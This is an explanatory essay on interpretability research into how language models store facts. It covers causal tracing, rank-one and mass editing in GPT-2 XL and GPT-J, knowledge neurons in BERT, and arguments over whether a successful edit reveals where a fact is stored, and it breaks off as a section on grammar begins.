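# Whether locating and editing facts in neural networks reveals how they produce outputs

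## How a language model answers a factual question, and what it means to intervene

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Given the words *The Space Needle is in downtown*, a competent model ranks *Seattle* as the most likely next word. The model learned this fact during training, and the fact now somehow depends on some of the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted.

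Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. One of their standard procedures is to find the part of a network that seems to hold a fact or behaviour, change that part, and check whether the output changes to match. In the best-known case, Meng, Bau and colleagues rewrote a single matrix in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They took the success of such edits as evidence about where and how the model stores facts. Other researchers have since argued that a successful edit shows much less than that.

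### From prompt to prediction

These models are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the prompt, it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Each vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

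Then come the layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so every token has a running total that builds up from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the arithmetic of one layer at one token is

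*h* (after) = *h* (before) + *a* + *m*

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* is the contribution of the attention heads and *m* is the contribution of the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron).

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one token to another. For the current token, a head computes weights for that token and each earlier one, which sum to one, and then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. In the Space Needle prompt, the model's prediction comes from the vector at the last token, *downtown*, so the landmark's name, several tokens earlier, can affect the prediction only if attention heads move information about it to that token. Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with no layers, which can use only the current token. At best, such a model could predict whatever usually follows *downtown*, much as *Obama* often follows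 *Barack*.

The MLP layer processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, typically to four times its length, and a simple nonlinear function transforms each of the resulting numbers. Another matrix then projects the result back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a common way to interpret these steps. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and the stronger the response, the more of that neuron's fixed vector the layer adds to the residual stream. On this reading, an MLP layer works something like a lookup table, with patterns as keys and vectors as contents, which is one reason people have looked for stored facts in the MLP layers.

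After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at *downtown* into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). In one plausible account, roughly the one Meng and colleagues proposed, MLP layers add the landmark's properties, including its city, at the subject's tokens, and attention heads in later layers copy the city to the token *downtown*. This is a hypothesis about the original mechanism, meaning the computation by which the unedited model produces its answer on ordinary input. The model could produce the same word with the work divided differently among its components.

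Because the layers' outputs are added together, the final score for *Seattle* can be split into a contribution from each head and each MLP layer. This split doesn't show how the components depend on one another, since each computes its contribution from what earlier components have added. A head in a late layer may contribute a great deal to the score while only passing on what it received. To find these dependencies, researchers have to intervene in the computation.

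### Changing activations and changing weights

An intervention can change a model's activations or its weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, and they last only for that run. Weights are the numbers set during training, which the model uses in every run.

The simplest way to intervene on activations is activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two landmarks. An experimenter runs the model on *The Louvre is in* and saves the output of every MLP layer. The experimenter then runs it on *The Colosseum is in*, but replaces one layer's output with the saved one and lets the rest of the computation continue. The experimenter compares the scores for *Paris* and *Rome*, then repeats the process for each layer.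 If replacing a layer's output raises the score for *Paris*, that output differs between the two landmarks in a way that affects later layers.

The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can detect. Both prompts here are English sentences about where something is, so patching between them will miss any component that handles English, or location in general. Replacing one with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would pick out the parts that deal with language.

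The direction of copying also affects what an experiment tests. If copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one restores the right answer, that state was enough to do so in that setting. Copying from the wrong run into the right one tests whether the model needed the original state. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, disrupting one leaves the answer unchanged, even though both are active. They also describe backup components, which do little until another component is disrupted and then take over part of its function. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

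A weight edit, by contrast, lasts. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* gives an example in which editing a model's stored parameters changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The edited model then writes that the tower is "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". The edit specified only the city, so the model supplied the fitting landmark itself. Results like this make weight edits look like changes to the model's knowledge rather than to one canned reply.

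The two interventions test somewhat different things. In the landmark example, the new activations are copied from another run. A weight edit requires new values, usually found by running an optimiser until the model produces the wanted output, and the change then applies to every later prompt, including untested ones. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), a study of neurons tied to particular entities, uses reversible changes to activations to separate what happens during recall from the effects of a permanent edit.

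### The disputed argument

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a pattern of reasoning that they find in a large part of the field. Researchers use some heuristic to choose a candidate location, record the model's internal states there, edit those states, and count the expected change in behaviour as support for the location. With the unstated step written out, and with weight edits included, the argument goes like this:

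1. A method picks out a site in the network.
2. Changing that site changes the output as predicted.
3. A site whose change has this effect must hold the fact. (This is the contested premise.)
4. So the original mechanism runs through that site.

The first two premises are experimental results, which critics mostly accept. Premise 3 is an inference from what a changed model does to what the unchanged model contains.

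There is a reasonable case that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. An edit that survives rewording and leaves the model's answers about other landmarks unchanged is unlikely to be luck. Meng and colleagues also tried their edit at many combinations of layer and token. It generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the same place that a separate patching procedure called causal tracing had already singled out. If the fact were stored somewhere else, this agreement would need another explanation.

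A successful edit has other possible explanations, though. The edit may open a route to the output that ordinary inputs leave inactive, known as a dormant pathway. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) sets the standard that a claim about mechanism concerns the computation of the unmodified model, and a patch can reproduce an output through components that take no part in that computation. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation. A model may have to transform its representation of the Space Needle several times before it can produce the city, and an edit at any of those stages could succeed without the fact being stored there. The chosen site may also be no more effective than others. Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads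 could make a model as truthful as edits to the heads their method had selected, and they concluded that this kind of success is little or no evidence of location.

The strength of the evidence from an intervention depends heavily on how freely the change could be chosen. When an optimiser searches for values at a site that make the model answer *Paris*, success shows only that the site can influence later layers enough to steer the answer, which is true of a great many sites. Copying in a state the model produced on another prompt leaves the experimenter less freedom, so success is stronger evidence.

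Loose wording hides the gap between premises 2 and 3. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. Typically, researchers described a patching result as showing that a component "encodes" something, or as finding *the* circuit for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled vocabulary and do not think it makes the findings unreliable.

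### Three meanings of "located here"

"Hold the fact" is ambiguous, and so is the phrase researchers use more often, that a fact is *located* at some site. Either phrase can mean that the information can be read out from that site, that the answer depends on the state there, or that changing the weights there changes the answer.

A house with its thermostat set to 20 degrees illustrates the problem of finding where a setting is located. Anyone can read the setting from a note on the fridge marked "heating: 20", but tearing up the note doesn't change the temperature of the rooms. The cable from the thermostat to the boiler carries only an on-off signal. Cutting it makes the house go cold, so the temperature depends on the cable, but nobody could read "20" from it. An electric heater stored in a cupboard had nothing to do with keeping the house at 20 degrees. If someone installs it in the living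 room and leaves it running at 23, the room warms to 23, as predicted. The reasoning of premise 3 would wrongly imply that the heater had held the original setting all along.

The dial on the thermostat passes all three tests, but experiments show that facts in a network need not. To test whether information is readable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal states as its input. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this work in *Probing Classifiers* and pointed out that a probe is disconnected from the model it examines. Early studies had largely assumed that the model uses what the probe finds.

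*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports two mismatches between what a probe can decode and what affects the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the tokens that represent the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens changed the answer, even though a probe could recover little of the count from them.

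How much an answer depends on one part of a model also doesn't necessarily predict how well editing that part will change the answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the success of edits to facts in the model GPT-J was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing had located those facts.

Of the three meanings, dependence is the closest to a claim about the original mechanism, but it doesn't establish where the model retrieves the fact. The answer can depend on a state that only passes the fact along, as the cable does.

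### What depends on the answer

Someone who corrects an error in a model wants the correction to hold however a user phrases the question. Researchers have traditionally tested an edit on the original prompt, on paraphrases, and on unrelated prompts whose answers should stay the same. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a stricter benchmark, QAEdit, which shows that edits can succeed less often under natural questions, free-form answers and repeated editing. Meng and colleagues reported that their edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so altering both takes two edits. These failures are easier to explain if an edit alters one route among several than if it changes a single record that every question draws on.

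Removing knowledge, such as private or dangerous information, is a harder test, because it fails if even one route to the information survives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that transformers can represent and process the same information redundantly across many components, so a component may account for only a fraction of how the model produces an output, even if removing it changes that output a great deal. A developer could disable such a component, see the answer disappear on the test prompts, and release a model that still gives the answer to other prompts.

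The same worry applies to explanations that people rely on for safety. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. They see mechanistic methods as most necessary for verifying that a capability is absent, for detecting intentions that do not show in the output, such as deception, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. An explanation based only on evidence that a site can steer the output would not support such conclusions.

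Some researchers take a more pragmatic view and judge a method by how well it does on carefully chosen test tasks, whether or not it has uncovered the mechanism. That may well be enough for somebody who only needs to change a particular output on a known set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to new situations only if the test has ruled out explanations of the model's internals that would fit the test results but fail elsewhere.

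## The Space Needle edit: causal tracing and rank-one editing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues argued for all four steps on one model, GPT-2 XL, and theirs is the strongest early case for the inference. In the first of two experiments, they intervened on activations to find the states on which a fact depends. In the second, they rewrote weights at the location they had found. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so it produces 384 residual-stream vectors for a prompt of eight tokens. The first experiment was meant to show which of these vectors matter for predicting *Seattle*.

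### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on the same prompt. In the clean run, the experimenter runs the model normally and saves every vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, the input vectors for the tokens of *Space Needle*. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so little information about the landmark survives and the probability of *Seattle* drops. The third run starts from the same noisy input, but the experimenter restores the vector from the clean run at one chosen token and layer, then lets the rest of the computation continue.

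Let P be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P∗ its probability in the corrupted run, and P∗(h) its probability when the experimenter restores the state h. Then

total effect = P − P∗

indirect effect of h = P∗(h) − P∗

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a single state raises it again. Suppose *Seattle* has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise, and 0.35 with noise and one state restored. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, half of the total.

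A large indirect effect isn't always informative. In any transformer, and for any fact, restoring the last layer's vector at the last token fully recovers the clean answer, because the prediction depends only on that vector.

### What the tracing found

Meng and colleagues averaged these quantities over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had a mean probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean runs and about 8.5 per cent with noise. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

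Two groups of states stood out. One was at the last token in the last layers, as expected. The discovery was a second group at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Its average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, so restoring one vector out of several hundred recovered nearly half of what the noise had destroyed. The model processes *Needle* before it reaches *is in downtown*, so the restored vector can't be an answer to a question about location. It must carry information about the landmark that later components can use to work out the city.

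To learn which components put that information there, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention heads separately. At the last subject token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLP outputs and 1.6 for the attention outputs. According to an appendix, they got these figures by restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, about a fifth of the network, because restoring the output of a single MLP layer had a negligible effect.

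A vector restored at a low layer can influence the answer because MLP layers above it, at the same token, transform it into something useful, or because attention heads read it more or less as it is. In a further test, Meng and colleagues blocked the first path by freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, then restored states as before. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept nearly all of theirs. Meng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the middle MLP layers turn a representation of the name into a representation of what the model has learned about the thing it names, and that this conversion is complete above those layers.

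Some of that pattern follows from the additions in the residual stream, because a state restored in an early layer has more frozen, corrupted outputs added to it afterwards than one restored in a later layer. But freezing the attention outputs also adds corrupted outputs, and it produced no comparable gap. The severed-path test is probably the paper's best evidence about the original mechanism, because it copies only states the model computed, without optimising anything to produce a chosen answer.

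Some facts did not follow the average pattern. The decisive token was *Windows* for the manufacturer of *Windows Media Player* and *Madame* for the place where Madame de Montesson died, in both cases the first word of the name. Other facts showed no decisive run of MLP layers anywhere in the subject.

The MLP result also depends on how the subject is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Gaussian noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable when they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers they restored together. Restoring several layers together also made the result look more localised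 than restoring each one separately and adding up the effects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that heavy noise puts a network into states that real text never produces, though their evidence for this comes from a different task. They don't call the noise results an illusion, and on some arithmetic problems in the larger model GPT-J, the swap gave the sharper peak. After noise, a restored state also has to supply everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark, whereas after a swap it only has to supply what distinguishes one landmark from another.

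The early site has held up across models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four newer models and finds the same MLP-dominated site at the last subject token in each. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in masked words and can use text on both sides of a token. Their results support Meng and colleagues. In a model that reads only from left to right, the last subject token might stand out only because it is the first place where the whole name is available. A bidirectional model could combine the parts of the name at any token, but the site still appears at the last subject token.

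### The localised factual association hypothesis

These traces led Meng and colleagues to hypothesise that middle MLP layers together add the subject's properties and later attention heads copy them to the last token of the prompt. This hypothesis localises a fact to the MLP layers, to a middle range of those layers, and to when the model processes the subject's last token.

This evidence came from activations, and a state that restores the answer may only be passing the fact along, so they tested the weights next. If an MLP layer works as this kind of memory, it should be possible to write a new entry into it.

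### Writing an entry into a matrix

ROME changes W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, which projects the neurons' activations back into the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as an associative memory. The activations form a key k, a vector that depends on the subject, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. One matrix can store many such pairs approximately if the keys are different enough.

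Let K be a matrix with all the old keys as its columns and V a matrix of their values. The derivation assumes that training has already made W the best fit to these pairs, in the sense of least squares. The task is to find a new matrix W′ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while sending one new key k∗ exactly to a new value v∗:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k∗ = v∗

The assumption about training means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, the usual condition for a least-squares fit. The constraint adds one term to the corresponding condition for the new matrix, which becomes W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ, where Λ is a column of unknown multipliers. Subtracting the first condition from the second removes V. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and therefore

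W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The second line comes from substituting the first into the constraint. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

The formula requires only C, not the old keys and values themselves, which are unknown. C measures how strongly the components of typical keys vary together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia. For the new key, they ran the model on short random texts ending in *Space Needle*, recorded the neurons' activations at the last subject token in layer 18, and averaged them. The random beginnings make the key less dependent on context.

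An optimiser chooses v∗. It starts with a vector in place of the MLP layer's output at *Needle* and adjusts it for up to 20 steps, until the rest of the network predicts *Paris*. A penalty discourages changes to the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. No weights change at this stage. The edit's link to Paris comes entirely from this search, and v∗ is simply a vector that makes the later layers predict *Paris*.

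### A memory with two dimensions

In a small example of the update, W and C are both the identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself. The new key is k∗ = (1, 0) and the new value is v∗ = (0, 2).

The old output for this key is (1, 0). The difference between the wanted and the old output is (−1, 2), and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 2). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0). Adding it to W gives

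W′ = a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1)

The edited key, (1, 0), now yields (0, 2), as required. The key (0, 1), at a right angle to it, still yields (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) lies partly in the edited direction, so its output moves by 0.6Λ, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2). With these numbers, that is the value meant for the edited key. If (1, 0) stood for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another Seattle landmark, the edit would have moved both to Paris.

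C is meant to limit such damage. Suppose the components of typical keys tend to rise and fall together, and C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The same calculation then changes the output for (0.6, 0.8) by only 0.2Λ, but it changes the output for (0, 1), which the first version didn't affect, by −0.5Λ. The formula keeps changes small for the kinds of keys that are common in the sample and allows larger changes for rarer ones.

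The formula also has a property that matters for the larger argument. Applying the new matrix to the new key gives Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗), and the old contents cancel. If W had been all zeros, with nothing stored in it, the edited matrix would have rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and k∗ would still yield (0, 2). ROME writes v∗ whether or not W held the old fact. (Real prompts produce keys slightly different from the averaged k∗, so in practice the match is close rather than exact.)

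So when the edited model completes the original prompt with *Paris*, that isn't evidence that the matrix once supplied *Seattle*. Any evidence from the edit that the matrix stored the fact has to come from prompts that weren't used in the formula or by the optimiser.

### What CounterFact measures

Meng and colleagues built a dataset for that purpose, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false fact to edit into the model. In one, Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow instead of Ankara. That record also includes rewordings of the statement and prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects for which the old answer is true and should not change. The neighbours include a Turkish broadcaster and the Turkish Red Crescent, both based in Ankara.

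Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the original prompt. The paraphrase score is the same share for the reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbour prompts on which the true object remains more probable than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, so a very low score on any one of them lowers it sharply.

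The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy of the model. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of one MLP matrix on the new statement, and the constrained version limits how much any weight can change. Knowledge Neurons alters a few selected neurons. Knowledge Editor and MEND use a second network trained to produce weight changes.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
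|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The methods have similar efficacy scores, as one would expect if almost any site can be used to steer the output. They differ more in the other two columns, where most of the other methods either fail to carry the edit over to new wording or also produce the new answer for neighbouring subjects. ROME's neighbourhood score is within three points of the unedited model's. The unedited score is the practical ceiling, since GPT-2 XL never had all these facts right.

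The scores slightly overstate the edits' success, because they measure only which of two objects is more probable. Meng and colleagues also report that, after a ROME edit, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. So the new object was usually more probable on paraphrases too, but by a smaller margin.

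Results were similar for longer passages. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, but it gave Robert Millikan, another physicist, the same field as before. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME and constrained fine-tuning for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

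Given these results, the new value at *Needle* evidently enters a stage of processing that the model uses to answer many different questions about the landmark. This makes it hard to dismiss the edit as a trained response to one string of words.

### The map of layers and tokens

To connect the two experiments, Meng and colleagues measured how well the edit worked at each layer and token. At the last subject token, performance on paraphrased prompts peaked at layer 18, within the band of middle layers that causal tracing had identified. They concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

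This agreement could have an explanation other than storage, because the last subject token is a good place to attach a fact about a subject even if the model never stored one there. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so the vector at *Needle* depends only on the words up to that point, not on how the sentence continues. It also differs from the vector for any other landmark. An edit keyed to it will therefore act in most sentences about the Space Needle and in few others. A key taken at *Space* would also match sentences about the Space Shuttle, and a key taken at *downtown* would change with the wording.

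A similar explanation may apply to the layers. In the first few, attention has not finished combining the words of the name into one vector. By the last ones, the heads that carry information to the end of the prompt have already read from the subject, so anything written there arrives too late. The new value therefore has to go into the layers between. On this account, tracing and editing agree because both depend on the same route from the subject to the prediction. That supports the part of the hypothesis about information flow, but it doesn't show what the matrix at layer 18 contributed before the edit.

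The best layer for an edit also depends on the editing method. When Meng and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning baselines, which alter the same kind of matrix, the best layer in GPT-2 XL was layer 1 for the plain version and layer 0 for the constrained one. If facts are stored where editing works best, these results imply that they are stored near the bottom of the network, far from the causal peak. One could discount the results because fine-tuning is a blunter tool and did worse than ROME even at its best, but that would mean abandoning the simple rule that editing success reveals location and judging which method to trust instead.

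For comparison, they also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the late site, which made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with *Rome*. When the prompt about the tower was worded differently, that model's output still described it as a symbol of France, whereas the ROME model's output described it as the symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that late attention only selects words for output. But the two edits also used different methods, and the table shows that constrained fine-tuning generalises poorly in MLP layers too.

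Meng and colleagues also conjectured that no layer in the middle range has a special role and that any of them could store any fact equally well, which bears on what it means to call a fact *located*. They based this partly on other researchers' finding that transformer layers can be reordered with little change in behaviour. ROME uses layer 18 as a convenient choice within the range.

If the hypothesis is right, a successful edit at layer 18 can't show that the Space Needle's city was stored there, since an edit at layer 16 or 20 should have worked about as well. The remaining claim is that facts about a subject come from MLP layers somewhere in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token. The tracing results also suggest this, because single MLP outputs had almost no effect and blocks of ten had a large one. The unedited model apparently combines contributions from several layers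 to produce *Seattle*, whereas the edited model produces *Paris* because of one large change to one matrix. Even if the hypothesis is correct, then, the edit changes how the model produces its answer as well as the answer itself.

The map also compares averages over many facts, and averages can agree where individual cases don't, as the fact-by-fact mismatch in GPT-J illustrates.

### From one edit to thousands

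Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a tool for studying storage and advised against using it for large-scale changes. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, for such changes. Based on the finding about blocks of layers, MEMIT spreads each edit over all the MLP layers that tracing implicated, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

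MEMIT first searches for a vector at the top of this range, at the last subject token, that makes the model predict the new object. It then works upwards through the layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Within a layer, a single formula handles the entire batch of edits:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

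Here K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the differences between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ contains the statistics of the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets the weight given to the old facts. ROME produces the new value exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting the new values against preserving the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 1).

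In GPT-J, MEMIT handled large numbers of edits better than ROME, though ROME generalised better with only a few. ROME worked well for up to 10 edits in a row and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits from CounterFact, it scored about 50 on all three measures, no better than choosing at random between the old object and the new one. MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbours, for a combined score of 85.8.

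MEMIT's success makes it harder to infer where a fact is stored from where an edit works. ROME alters one matrix and MEMIT alters six, but both can produce much the same change in a model's answers. If a successful edit identified where a fact was stored, the two methods would give different locations for the same fact.

MEMIT's weight changes also reach their target only approximately. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, separated the search for a target vector from the step that spreads it over the weights. After one pass of MEMIT over 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object was the model's top answer in 79 per cent of cases, and after four passes in more than 99 per cent. Most of the improvement came from repeating the spreading step. So an edit can also fail because the weight update misses a target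 that would have worked, regardless of where the fact is.

By 2026 this family of editors had grown large. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its members as versions of one objective with two weighted terms, one for getting the new facts right and one for keeping the old outputs unchanged. ROME is the case where the first term has unlimited weight, and AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that restricts each change to directions the old keys do not use, is the case where the second does. MEMIT lies in between. The objective does not include whether the matrix held the fact before the edit.

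Much recent work concerns edits made one after another. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by the 25th edit, ROME had lost both its earlier edits and the model's unrelated answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while MEMIT survived the same test in GPT-J. Over longer sequences, in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within about 2,000 edits. They attribute these failures to weights that keep growing as edits accumulate, and derive an update that gives the same matrix as making all the edits at once. With this update, Qwen3-8B still produced 91.3 per cent of the new answers after 10,000 CounterFact edits, and its general abilities had barely declined. However, it gave the new answer to only 49.0 per cent of the paraphrases and kept its original answer on only 8.8 per cent of the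 unrelated prompts.

Ren, Song and colleagues are more pessimistic about the entire approach in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026). They let models answer freely and had another model judge the meaning of the answers. In these tests, every method that changes weights did much worse than its published scores, and most collapsed after repeated edits. AlphaEdit held up best, but in Llama 3.1 it scored under 9 per cent both on leaving unrelated answers unchanged and on questions that require reasoning from the new fact. A simple method that retrieves the new fact and puts it in the prompt beat all of them. In models trained to reason at length, edits produced the right next word, but the reasoning that followed often went back to the outdated fact.

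Researchers have since adapted ROME's method to other parts of the network. Some models from 2026 contain tables of vectors that they look up by short sequences of words, separately from the MLP layers. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) search for a target vector much as ROME does, then write it into these tables without changing the rest of the model. Their edits score 99.5 on CounterFact's original prompts, 97.0 on paraphrases and 85.2 on neighbours. To support the claim that the tables hold facts, Cai and colleagues cite a different kind of experiment, in which the tables' developers switched them off. Factual recall suffered badly, but the model could still understand and reason about information given in the prompt.

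## Knowledge neurons: testing single neurons on facts, grammar and planted text

Before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a fact is located in about four neurons in the whole network, a much smaller location than an MLP matrix. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks and can use the words on both sides. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

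### Scoring a neuron

Dai and colleagues wanted to know how much each neuron contributes to the probability of *Dublin* when a model fills in the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used integrated gradients, a method that measures the gradient, or how fast that probability changes as the neuron's activation changes, at many points between zero and the neuron's actual activation. Measuring the gradient only at the actual activation can miss an important neuron, because small changes around that value may not affect the probability.

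Let w be the neuron's activation on this prompt, and let P(v) be the probability of the right answer when an experimenter sets the neuron to v. Then

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

In words, the experimenter raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation, averages the slope of the probability over that range, and multiplies the average by the normal activation. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

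With only one neuron moving, the formula reduces to something simpler. An average slope times a distance is a total change, so

score = P(w) − P(0)

The score is therefore how much the probability of *Dublin* would fall if this one neuron were switched off. If the probability is 0.40 with the neuron on and 0.31 with it off, the score is 0.09.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They expected some of these to deal with grammar or particular words, so they added a second filter. Their dataset, ParaRel, phrases each relation in an average of about nine ways, and they kept only neurons that passed the first test in a large enough share of a fact's prompts. They set this cut-off at 70 per cent, then adjusted it in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five. The small number is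 therefore partly a result of the tuning, and isn't good evidence that BERT concentrates a fact in so few neurons.

The procedure selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts, mostly in the top layers. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. This overlap is more informative than the count because the procedure doesn't force unrelated facts to have different neurons.

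### Turning the neurons down and up

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.40 would fall to about 0.28 or rise to about 0.52. For comparison, Dai and colleagues tested other neurons chosen only for their high activation. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47 per cent, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27 per cent.

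The first of these results is close to circular. The score already measures the effect of setting a neuron to zero, so zeroing high-scoring neurons should lower the probability. The comparison neurons were not chosen for this effect. Doubling is a somewhat fairer test because it takes the neurons outside the range over which the score was computed.

Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on text from the web. The average was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object hidden, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject, with a random word hidden. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" (5.77) and much less to a sentence calling Dublin the country's most iconic destination (1.27). So the neurons don't respond only to the two names, though they could be responding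 to the word *capital*.

To rewrite a fact, Dai and colleagues took the vector that each selected neuron adds to the residual stream, subtracted the embedding of the old answer, and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. This shows that the selected neurons have unusual influence on the output. As with ROME, though, a successful edit is weak evidence of what the neuron's vector contained before. The edits were also unreliable, and the method had the lowest efficacy of all the editing methods in Meng and colleagues' comparison with ROME.

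### The same method applied to grammar

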